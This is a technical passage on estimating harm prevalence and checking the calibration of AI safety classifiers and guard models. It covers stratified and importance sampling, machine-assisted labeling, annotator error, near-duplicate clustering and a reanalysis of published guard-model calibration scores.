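With 200 labels at each score, each labeled message scored 0.001 represents 4,500 messages per million, while one scored 0.9 represents about six. Finding one more harmful message at the lowest score would raise the estimated number of harmful messages by 4,500 per million, almost half the true total. About 82% of such samples contain no harmful message at that score, so the ±43% in the table describes the typical spread across samples but is a poor guide to the error in any one of them.

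A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

(Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²,

where aᵢ is the weight of message i. For the equal allocation it is 246, so uneven weights waste three quarters of the 1,000 labels. This applies to quantities unrelated to the score, such as the share of messages written in Spanish. For total harm, the same labels are worth about 2,100 random ones, because the oversampled strata are the ones where labels vary most. The formula is therefore most useful as a warning to anyone reusing labels for a question they weren't chosen to answer.

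Importance sampling gives each message its own chance of selection. A message selected at q times the random rate gets a weight of 1/q. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) update these chances as labels arrive and suggest mixing in some purely random draws if the labels may be reused. If a tenth of the draws are random, no message can have a weight above 10.

They tested the method on seven datasets by estimating the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases caught). On a dataset with 1,075 negative examples for every positive one, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the importance sampling methods. Since this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, random sampling would need roughly ten times as many labels to match them. On a dataset with balanced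 classes, random sampling was competitive.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar saving in labels, up to tenfold, for image categories that make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. The method alternates between recalibrating the scores on the labels collected so far and using the new scores to choose the next batch. With as few as 100 labels, the variance of the estimated F1 score was 0.005, which still leaves a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

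Machine learning researchers call this kind of selection active testing. They often use a second, less compute-intensive model to predict which labels will be informative. *Active Testing* (2021) shows that weighting removes the bias this selection introduces and can reduce the variance. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the compute needed to choose the examples.

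Weighting can also cancel the benefit of choosing which messages to label. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that importance-weighted versions of active testing did no better than random sampling on any of four question-answering benchmarks. The cheaper model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the tested model, so those questions were rarely selected and had very large weights when they were.

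Their alternative sorts questions into five strata by how much the cheaper model's ten answers to each disagree, then applies an approximate Neyman allocation. It saved 22.9% of labels on average. The saving is modest partly because they add 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation as a safeguard. The standard deviation itself can't exceed 0.5, so the rule never favors one stratum over another by more than 5 to 3. These benchmarks also leave less to gain, because wrong answers are far more common on them than harmful messages are in ordinary traffic.

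### Harm among the lowest scores

Sampling by score barely reduces the number of labels needed for the 90% of messages that score 0.001. Estimating their harm rate to within ±20% takes about 96,000 labels from that stratum, compared with 107,000 from a random sample of all messages. Smaller samples give only a loose upper limit. Even if none of the 590 messages sampled from this stratum under the Neyman allocation are harmful, the rule of three means the stratum could still contain up to about 4,600 harmful messages per million messages of all scores, five times what the scores predict for it.

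Recall has the same problem, since it depends on how many harmful messages the classifier misses. Marchant and Rubinstein show that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall is inversely proportional to prevalence. In the running example, the classifier catches 55% of harmful messages at a threshold of 0.5. Measuring this to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 harmful messages, which requires labeling about 38,000 random messages.

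Poms and colleagues address this difficulty by searching only the highest-scoring examples at first, then gradually widening the search as labels accumulate. This adds a slight bias but greatly reduces variance. The trade-off is riskier for a safety classifier, because a search that never reached the messages scored 0.001 would leave out 900 harmful messages per million and put recall at 60% instead of 55%.

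A second signal can help if it separates messages that have the same score. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small models, called probes, to predict from a safety classifier's internal state whether its verdict was wrong. On one dataset, the probes caught 70% of the unsafe items that the classifier Llama Guard 3 had labeled safe. Probes given only the classifier's score caught 22%, because many of these items had confidently safe scores.

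Suppose a signal like this flags 1% of the messages scored 0.001, and that 1% contains 70% of the stratum's harmful messages. If the operator splits the stratum into flagged and unflagged messages, the labels needed for ±20% fall from 96,000 to about 38,000. Most of those labels would still go to the unflagged part, where harmful messages are even rarer than in the whole stratum.

### Correcting an enriched sample

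Sampling more high-scoring messages doesn't change the harm rate at each score, so correcting each score's share of the sample is enough. Many labeled sets instead combine harmful examples from user reports or past incidents with harmless ones, which changes the harm rate at every score.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message with score s is harmful are

π/(1 − π) × f₁(s)/f₀(s),

where π is the prevalence, and f₁(s) and f₀(s) are the fractions of harmful and harmless messages that get this score. If enrichment changes only the prevalence, from π in traffic to π′ in the sample, then

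odds in traffic = odds in sample × [π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)].

If half the sample is harmful but only 1% of traffic is, this multiplies the odds of harm by 1/99. A harm rate of 90% at a score of 0.9 then becomes about 8%, as in the first section's example.

The distortion can also make a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on its own traffic look miscalibrated. Suppose the operator tests the calibrated running example on a set in which half the messages are harmful. The harm rate would be 50% among messages scored 0.01 and 92% among those scored 0.1, and the unweighted ECE would be about 32%. To restore the traffic figures, the operator can weight each harmful example by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each harmless one by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

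Weighting can't supply examples that the sample lacks. Of 500 harmless messages in a balanced set of 1,000, only about two would score 0.5, and there is a 6% chance that any would score 0.9. The estimate of how often alarms are false depends on those few messages, so the set is almost useless for checking the harm rate at high scores. A benchmark that contains only harmful examples can't be corrected, because it provides no estimate of f₀.

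The calibration slope is an exception because the correction multiplies the odds by the same factor at every score. This leaves the slope unchanged, so the operator doesn't need to know the prevalence. By the formula in the previous section, a slope interval 0.3 wide needs about 570 labels if the set is balanced, compared with 4,700 if it is random. The operator still has to find about 285 harmful messages that are typical of those in traffic.

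All of these corrections assume that harmful and harmless messages each have the same distribution of scores in the labeled set as in real traffic. This assumption fails if the collected harmful examples are more blatant than usual. If they score 0.9 twice as often as real harmful messages do, the corrected probability of 8% should be about 4%. The assumption also fails if the harmless examples are deliberately confusing, such as questions about preventing poisoning, because these get high scores more often than ordinary harmless messages.

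A similar failure occurs when enrichment affects the training data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the prevalence correction worked for models trained after discarding majority-class examples but not for those trained with synthetic minority examples, because the synthetic examples had changed what the minority class looked like as well as its size.

Traffic can also change in ways unrelated to prevalence, such as an influx of users from another country. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a condition for calibration to survive a change in the mix of inputs when each input's chance of being harmful stays the same. The messages at each score must have the same average chance of being harmful before and after the change. Labels from the old traffic can't confirm this, so the operator needs at least some from the new traffic.

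### Adding machine-made labels

A language model can label a million messages for much less than human reviewers would charge, but its labels may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label. In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimated harm rate is

λ × (average machine label on messages without human labels) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on messages with both.

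The second part corrects the machine's bias, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the machine labels are. The λ that minimizes the variance is the covariance of the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels. With this λ and plentiful machine labels, the variance and the number of human labels needed both fall by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine labels.

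A good machine labeler saves fewer human labels when harm is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. If half of all messages are harmful, it saves 78% of the human labels. If only 1% are harmful, about two thirds of its flags are false and the saving falls to 27%. The best value of λ, the weight given to the machine's labels, is then about 0.3. Setting λ to 1 would double the variance relative to using human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* (Su, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes PPI++, an improved version of prediction-powered inference that adapts λ to the quality of the predictions.

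The classifier's own scores can serve as the machine labels. In the running example, this reduces the human labels needed to estimate total harm by 34%, the same reduction as replacing the prevalence term with the Brier score in the previous section. But it doesn't reduce the number needed to estimate the harm rate at one score, because every message with that score has the same machine label. Machine labels help with calibration only if they add information beyond the score. For example, if a separate model agrees with human reviewers on 80% of both the harmful and the harmless messages scored 0.5, the human labels needed for a margin of 5 points at that score fall from 384 to about 250. These reductions assume that the human labels are correct.

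### Many categories with few labels each

An operator with hundreds of harm categories or customer policies may have only a handful of labels for each. In *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, Li and Yang (2026) work out how much the labels for some categories can improve the estimates for others. They call each category a question. Each question has its own curve linking the score to the true probability, and the curve never falls as the score rises. The goal is to estimate all the curves with a low average squared error, which equals the excess Brier score after recalibration.

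For m questions with n labels each, they prove that the best achievable worst-case loss is, up to constant factors,

(mn)^(−2/3) + min(τ², 1/n) + min(τ², V², (V/n)^(2/3)).

The first term is the error in estimating the shape that the curves share, and every label helps reduce it. The other terms are the error from each question's departure from that shape, where τ limits the size of the departure and V limits how much it varies along the score scale. The estimator can either fit a question's departure using that question's n labels or ignore it, whichever gives the smaller error.

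Li and Yang give an example with 300 questions and 16 labels each. Ignoring constant factors, estimating a question's curve from its own labels alone gives a loss of about 0.16, while estimating the shared shape from all the labels gives a loss of about 0.0035. Learning a constant offset for each question adds at most about 0.06. If the questions' curves differ from the shared one by less than 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per question (here, 25 percentage points), ignoring the differences achieves the best possible rate.

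One paper recommends fitting one curve to all the labels, then adding a correction for each question. The limit on the size of these corrections should be chosen once for all questions. In the paper's simulations, choosing a method separately for each question led to losses up to 14.6 times those of the best fixed method, while choosing once for all questions kept losses below 1.4 times those of the best fixed method.

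These results are about improving scores, and they don't reduce the number of labels needed to verify calibration for a particular category. The guarantee holds on average across questions, so a few categories could remain badly calibrated. The theorem also assumes that scores are continuous and have the same distribution for every question, but the distributions are unlikely to match if some categories are much rarer than others. Its label count includes harmless messages as well as harmful ones, and at a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 16 labeled messages contains a harmful one only about 15% of the time.

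The lower limits on loss don't apply to calibration error alone. If all the questions share one curve, assigning every message the same score, the overall harmful fraction, removes all the information in the original scores but has an expected squared calibration error of at most 1/(4mn), or 0.00005 in the example with 300 questions.

### Auditing a classifier as traffic changes

Even a well-chosen sample goes out of date. Sandoval and Topcu use their probes to monitor traffic and request human review only when the estimated error rate seems to have risen. They tested this on recorded traffic classified by Llama Guard 3, gradually adding messages from a harm category that the probes hadn't seen. A language model supplied the reference labels.

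The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when new messages made up 11.5% of the traffic. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs with no change. In a separate experiment, each alarm triggered an audit of 300 labels to refit the probes, with up to three more batches if the first wasn't enough. Another 300 labels were used to test whether recall and the rate of wrongful blocks were within 5 points of their earlier values. This procedure repaired 79 of 100 cases, using a median of 600 labels per case and a maximum of 1,500.

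The test was noisy because the standard error of recall was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted change. In one case, 13 audits using 3,720 labels produced no repair that passed. But a refitted version that failed another 300-label test passed on a larger set of 2,820. The 300-label test contained only 47 unsafe items, while measuring recall to within 5 points would have taken about 270, or 1,700 labels at the same prevalence.

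Sandoval and Topcu would also reconsider their choice of fitting method if the calibration split, the labeled examples used to convert a probe's output into a probability, had fewer than about 100 examples or fewer than 15 in the rarer class. They didn't test this threshold, and it applies to fitting a simple curve, which takes far less data than checking whether the curve is accurate. If 15 of 100 examples belong to the rarer class, its overall rate is uncertain by 7 points in either direction, even before anyone divides the examples by score. In the running example, finding 15 harmful messages would take about 1,500 random labels.

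An audit that labels messages only after an alarm can also miss a change completely. Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another, and two of their five sequences ended with a category that never triggered an alarm. Because no messages were labeled in those cases, nobody could tell whether the change was harmless. An operator who relies on such a monitor therefore still needs to label a regular random sample that includes messages with the lowest scores.

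## Label errors and near-duplicate examples

The sample sizes in earlier sections apply only if every label is correct and independent of the others. Wrong labels bias the estimate, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that bias. Near-duplicate messages make the estimate less precise than the same number of independent messages would.

### Wrong labels when harm is rare

Suppose annotators mark 1% of safe messages as harmful and miss 10% of harmful ones. If 1% of messages are really harmful, the share labeled harmful is

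0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0189,

or 1.89%. More than half of these messages are safe, because the annotators see 99 safe messages for every harmful one. With 1,000 random labels, a typical 95% interval for prevalence runs from 1.0% to 2.7%. With 100,000 labels it runs from 1.81% to 1.97%, so the larger sample only makes the wrong figure more precise.

Dobi and colleagues point out that false alarms matter most when harm is rare. Missing 10% of harmful messages lowers the measured prevalence by at most a tenth, but false alarms can raise it by much more. If 0.1% of messages are harmful and 0.1% of harmless messages are mislabeled as harmful, about half of the messages labeled harmful are actually harmless. Pinterest's team therefore tunes its labeling model mainly to avoid false alarms, and doesn't trust a sudden rise in measured prevalence until someone has checked the labels.

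The same errors distort calibration. The table shows what these annotators would report for the calibrated running example.

| Score | True harm rate | Share labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81.1% |

Even with unlimited labels, the ECE would be 1.0%, more than three times the faulty version's true error. The calibration slope would be about 0.59, worse than the faulty version's 0.81 with correct labels.

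Most of the errors are harmless messages labeled harmful, so an expert can correct them by rechecking only the messages labeled harmful, which are fewer than 2% of the sample. Measured prevalence then falls to 0.9%, and the only remaining errors are harmful messages labeled harmless.

Majority votes help if annotators make different mistakes. If three annotators make independent errors, the measured prevalence would be almost exactly 1%. But if half of the false alarms come from messages that mislead everyone, it would still be about 1.5%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that neither majority votes nor larger samples remove the bias in ECE in general.

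Recalibrating a classifier on wrong labels can also make its calibration worse. Hanada and Futami simulated annotators with known error rates on four tabular datasets. Platt scaling fitted to the uncorrected labels raised the average ECE on all four, in one case from 6.4% to 14.0%. With corrected labels, the ECE in that case fell to 2.0%.

### Correcting for known error rates

If r is the share of harmful messages that annotators catch and f is the share of safe messages they wrongly flag, the standard correction is

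corrected prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.01, the true rate. For ECE, Hanada and Futami apply the same correction to each label. A "harmful" label becomes (1 − 0.01)/0.89 = 1.11 and a "safe" label becomes −0.01/0.89 = −0.011. On average, the corrected labels in a bin then equal the bin's true harm rate. The correction requires the error rates to be the same at every score, which is doubtful if borderline messages tend to get middling scores.

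The operator usually has to estimate r and f from messages whose true labels experts have established. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where p is the measured prevalence, θ is the corrected one, n is the number of ordinary labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and harmful messages that the experts checked. The table applies this to a true prevalence of 1%.

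| Data | 95% margin for prevalence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 correct labels | ±0.20 points |
| 10,000 noisy labels, error rates known exactly | ±0.30 points |
| 10,000 noisy labels, error rates estimated from 1,000 safe and 100 harmful messages | ±0.75 points |

Nearly all of the extra uncertainty in the last row comes from the false alarm rate, because annotators would wrongly flag only about ten of the 1,000 safe messages, too few to estimate that rate precisely. Even with unlimited noisy labels, reducing the margin to ±0.20 points would take about 12,000 expert-checked safe messages. Experts could measure prevalence that precisely by labeling about 10,000 random messages themselves, so the correction saves them no work here.

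The correction can also give impossible results. Among 900 messages scored 0.001, these annotators would wrongly flag about nine and correctly flag about one. In roughly a third of such samples, they would flag fewer than nine in total, and the corrected harm rate would be negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an automated judge of transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover a rate from a judge that never flags anything.

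Error rates measured on one kind of content may be wrong for another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a language model's safety verdicts with a human's on 855 pairs of responses, one from an agent without memory and one from an agent with memory. The model wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses from the agent without memory, but 112 of 678 from the agent with memory. Using the error rates from the responses without memory to correct the model's verdicts on those with memory would give an unsafe rate of 32%, but the human judged 21% of them unsafe.

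### How often human annotators disagree

Studies usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement between annotators and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, two annotators agreed on 85.8% of 1,440 responses, with a kappa of 0.71. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, where disagreement is to be expected.

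If the two Arabic annotators were equally accurate and made independent errors at the same rate on safe and unsafe responses, each was wrong about 8% of the time. At a prevalence of 1%, an 8% false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than there are unsafe messages. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary traffic, which contains many more obviously safe messages than a benchmark does, but we can't tell how much lower from agreement on a benchmark.

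Kappa also depends heavily on prevalence. Two independent annotators with the error rates from the first example would have a kappa of 0.80 if half the messages were harmful. At a prevalence of 1%, they would agree on 97.9% of messages but have a kappa of only 0.42. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for responses translated into five languages. One judge's safety verdicts on advice in areas such as finance matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because the judge gave nearly every response the same verdict.

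A difference in strictness between annotators affects calibration more than scattered disagreement does. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 of 1,050 prompt-response pairs as harmful and another marked 103. If a classifier's scores predicted 130 harmful pairs, its observed-to-expected ratio would be 1.24 according to the first annotator and 0.79 according to the second. Whether the labels apply to prompts or to prompt-response pairs matters even more. In the full dataset, 53% of prompts carried a malicious label, but only 3.7% of the prompt-response pairs were harmful.

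### Language models as labelers

On some datasets, language models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found this on 80 examples, where model and human verdicts on final responses had a kappa of 0.74. Sandoval and Topcu labeled with GPT-5-Nano and measured a kappa of 0.84 against human labels on one dataset and 0.77 on another.

But the models' errors are often false alarms, which do more damage than misses when harm is rare. In a check of 500 responses for *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a safety method for audio models, the judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) counted 748 false alarms and 270 misses when a model relabeled a hate speech dataset.

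A judge's error rate also changes with the style of the response and the type of attack. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of responses raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks designed to elicit harmful content. That result overstates the problem for ordinary use, because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, which removed most of the easy cases.

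The same work found that on some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. A panel of language models therefore can't replace human labels, and humans need to label some messages of the same kind that the models will label.

### When there is no single right label

Not all disagreement between annotators comes from labeling errors. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists couldn't reliably agree on whether AI responses about mental health were appropriate, because they worked from different clinical frameworks. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item and a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.24.

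For such messages, an operator can define the target as the share of annotators who would call a message harmful. A score of 0.3 is then calibrated if, on average, 30% of annotators call messages with that score harmful. The correction for error rates no longer applies, because it requires each message to have one true label.

Suppose a score is meant to predict the share of annotators who would call a message harmful, and that share is exactly 30% for every message scored 0.3. A panel of three that labels by majority vote would call 21.6% of these messages harmful, and a very large panel would call almost none of them harmful. Measured against these labels, the scores would look too high even though they match the share they are meant to predict.

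A single rating from a randomly chosen annotator gives an unbiased estimate of the share. For a fixed number of ratings, spreading them over more messages gives the most precise average, unless the share is the same for every message. The ratings also need to come from many annotators, because labeling more messages doesn't average out one person's strictness. The share also depends on which population the annotators are drawn from, since *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that culture affects safety ratings even in general-purpose datasets.

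### Near-duplicates and the design effect

Test sets often contain many prompts made from the same template, attack method or conversation. Statisticians call each such group a cluster. Annotators tend to judge prompts in a cluster alike, so each additional one adds less information than a new, unrelated prompt would.

Suppose each cluster has m labels, each with variance σ², and any two labels in a cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum includes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², for a total of mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Independent labels would give mσ². The ratio is the design effect,

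1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size. (Uneven weights, as in the previous section, reduce the effective sample size further.) The table uses a correlation of 0.3.

| Prompts | Templates | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7 | 165 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 | 769 |

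Writing ten times as many prompts from the same 50 templates adds almost nothing, because with a within-template correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size can never exceed 50/0.3 ≈ 167. Adding templates works much better.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for repeated answers to one prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. For calibration, the relevant correlation is that of the difference between label and score across prompts from the same template. If the scores already reflect what those prompts have in common, little correlation remains.

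Clustering also raises the noise floor of ECE. With 1,000 independent labels and 15 bins, the floor was 3.9%. If the 1,000 labels instead come from 50 templates, labels from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, and each template's prompts all fall into one bin, the floor rises to about 10%. The simulation test for calibration would then report miscalibration far too often, because it draws every label independently.

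Near-duplicates also make a sample with no harmful messages less reassuring. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent labels with no harmful messages give an upper limit of 0.3% on the harmful rate. If the prompts come from 50 templates and annotators always judge prompts from the same template alike, the sample amounts to 50 observations and the limit rises to about 6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts alongside one from a model of the clustering, because the exact formula isn't designed for an effective sample size.

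Kaur also shows why reports need to state what they count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with harmful responses. Readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

Whether clustering matters also depends on the claim. A simple random sample of one month's messages has no design effect for claims about that month, even if a few users sent most of the harmful ones. For claims about later months, when other users will be active, the number of users in the sample can matter more than the number of messages.

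### Resampling and splitting by cluster

An analyst doesn't need to know ρ to account for clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error of an average that adds a term for each pair of examples in the same cluster. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of individual examples, also works for measures without a simple formula, such as the calibration slope. For the 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, each repetition draws 50 templates at random, with replacement, and includes all of a template's prompts each time that template is drawn.

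The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the prompts within each template. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared the two on simulated texts by different people. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the hierarchical version. With about three texts each, the cluster bootstrap did well and the hierarchical one was slightly too cautious. (Both versions included a small adjustment for proportions near 0 or 1.)

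Formulas based on the effective sample size need an adjustment when there are few clusters. Anglin multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from the t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. For 50 templates, this lowers it from 149 to about 142.

Resampling by cluster still adds noise to ECE twice, as the ordinary bootstrap does. The debiased estimate also needs a change, because it assumes that the product of two different messages' errors averages zero when the classifier is calibrated. This assumption can fail for two messages from the same template, so the analyst should use only pairs from different templates.

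Resampling can account for label errors at the same time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of scientific peer reviews, resampling whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it draws new error rates for the automated judge from their estimated distributions and applies the standard correction.

Near-duplicates also have to stay together when an analyst splits the data, for instance to recalibrate on one half and test on the other. A random split of the 1,000 prompts would put about ten from each template in each half. The recalibration would then fit quirks of the 50 templates that the test half shares, so the scores would look better calibrated than they would be on new templates. Assigning 25 whole templates to each half avoids this. Anglin makes an exception for classifiers used only on texts from the same sources, but a safety classifier will normally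 have to handle new users and new attacks.

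## What published calibration scores for guard models can support

Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of calibration in guard models in October 2024. They tested nine guards on 12 public datasets, using ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and concluded that guards tend to be overconfident, especially under attack. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for classifying responses (MD-Judge). They gave no confidence intervals, but listed the number of safe and harmful examples in 11 of the datasets, which is enough to estimate how much of each result could be noise.

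### Dataset sizes and noise floors

Liu and colleagues measure confidence in the verdict, which is never below 0.5, so at most 8 of the 15 bins can contain examples. The table gives estimates of the noise floor for two hypothetical, perfectly calibrated guards. One has confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The other is saturated, with 90% of its confidences in the top bin, where they average 0.99, and the rest spread over the other seven bins. Most of the real guards are closer to the saturated one.

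| Dataset | Safe | Harmful | Share harmful | Floor, saturated | Floor, spread | ECE of tested guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 1,158 | 522 | 31% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 9.0% to 33.8% |
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 2,491 | 362 | 13% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 8.2% to 20.5% |
| Aegis (prompts) | 126 | 233 | 65% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 12.0% to 34.7% |
| XSTest (prompts) | 250 | 200 | 44% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% to 23.5% |
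| WildGuardMix (prompts) | 971 | 754 | 44% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 8.0% to 28.6% |
| SimpleSafetyTests (prompts) | 0 | 100 | 100% | – | – | 4.4% to 32.6% |
| HarmBench (prompts) | 0 | 239 | 100% | – | – | 6.3% to 68.1% |
| BeaverTails (responses) | 894 | 1,106 | 55% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 10.9% to 32.3% |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 9.4% to 30.9% |
| HarmBench (responses) | 326 | 270 | 45% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 12.8% to 27.2% |
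| WildGuardMix (responses) | 1,440 | 285 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 7.7% to 52.5% |

On each of the six datasets with about 1,700 examples or more, even the best guard's ECE is more than three times the higher of the two floors, so noise can't explain the miscalibration. The ECE values are also fairly precise. When calibration gaps are much larger than the noise, ECE varies by chance about as much as accuracy does, which is roughly 2 percentage points either way for 1,725 labels and 80% accuracy.

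MD-Judge's lead on responses also looks reliable, because it has the lowest ECE on all three large response sets, by 3 to 7 points.

### Which way the guards err

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the evidence for overconfidence comes from reliability diagrams. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues find overconfidence in six of the nine guards: three versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and two HarmBench classifiers. They exclude MD-Judge and both Aegis guards from this finding, so the general claim of overconfidence in their abstract is too broad.

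In the published results, the first Llama Guard misses 61% of the harmful WildGuardMix prompts (about 460) and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones (about 23). Most of its confident mistakes are therefore "safe" verdicts, which suggests that its harm scores on this dataset are too low.

Its overall error rate is 28%, almost the same as its ECE of 28.6%. This is typical of a saturated guard, because when confidence is always near 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy is close to the error rate. Llama Guard 2, by contrast, has an ECE of 26.8% but an error rate of only 21%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, some of those verdicts must be underconfident, because overconfidence alone can't make ECE exceed the error rate.

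Label mistakes also affect the ECE of a saturated guard, because every disagreement with a label counts as an error. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from the Aegis dataset. The models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91) but less well with the dataset's labels (0.68 and 0.61), which corresponds to disagreeing on four or five items. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that disputed labels could account for part of the high ECE on Aegis.

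### Groups of 33 to 69 responses

Liu and colleagues also report that guards are less reliable on responses from some language models than from others. They grouped responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, by the model that wrote the response. Each of the ten groups has 33 to 69 responses. At these sizes, the noise floor is about 4% to 5% for a saturated guard and 11% to 15% for one with evenly spread confidences.

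If a guard model is 80% accurate on each of two groups of 50 responses, its ECE can easily differ by 15 points between them by chance alone. Most reported differences are smaller than that. For example, WildGuard's ECE is 18.6% on 37 responses from Starling and 25.4% on 38 from OpenChat, and this 6.8-point gap is no evidence of a real difference. WildGuard's largest gap, between 9.2% on Qwen's responses and 37.3% on Koala's, is probably real, even though the largest of 45 pairwise gaps is likely to be inflated by chance.

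Splitting the data also seems to have raised the measured error. The permissive version of the Aegis guard has an ECE of 12.1% on all 602 responses, but between 17.4% and 36.3% on each of the ten groups. Some of the increase may come from real calibration errors that cancel when the groups are combined, but small samples would produce the same pattern even if the guard were equally well calibrated on all ten models.

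### Why all-harmful test sets can't measure calibration

SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompt set contain only harmful prompts. The harmful fraction is therefore 1 in every bin, and the ECE for the probability of harm is 1 minus the average score, however the scores are binned. A classifier that gives every message a score of 1 gets a perfect ECE of zero, while the calibrated running example would have an ECE of 65% on its own harmful messages. Measuring the calibration of the guard's confidence in its predicted label doesn't help, because a guard that calls everything harmful with full confidence still gets an ECE of zero.

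Contextual calibration shows how misleading this can be. It divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for an empty input, here a single space, and then rescales the results. WildGuard gives the space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the adjustment multiplies a prompt's odds of harm by about 200, which raises a harm score of 0.01 to about 0.67.

This reduced WildGuard's ECE on the two all-harmful sets, from 4.4% to 0.2% on one and from 6.3% to 0.1% on the other. It raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set, where most prompts are safe. The table shows how the two all-harmful sets affect the average for each guard.

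| Guard | All seven prompt sets, before and after | Without the two all-harmful sets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% → 25.8% | 19.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% → 20.0% | 20.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% → 15.4% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7% → 21.7% | 19.7% → 15.2% |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0% → 21.8% | 15.5% → 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% → 24.1% | 18.1% → 33.7% |

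Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works well for prompts. Across all seven datasets, it lowers the average calibration error for five of the six guard models. Without the datasets that contain only harmful prompts, it lowers the average for only two, and WildGuard's average nearly doubles.

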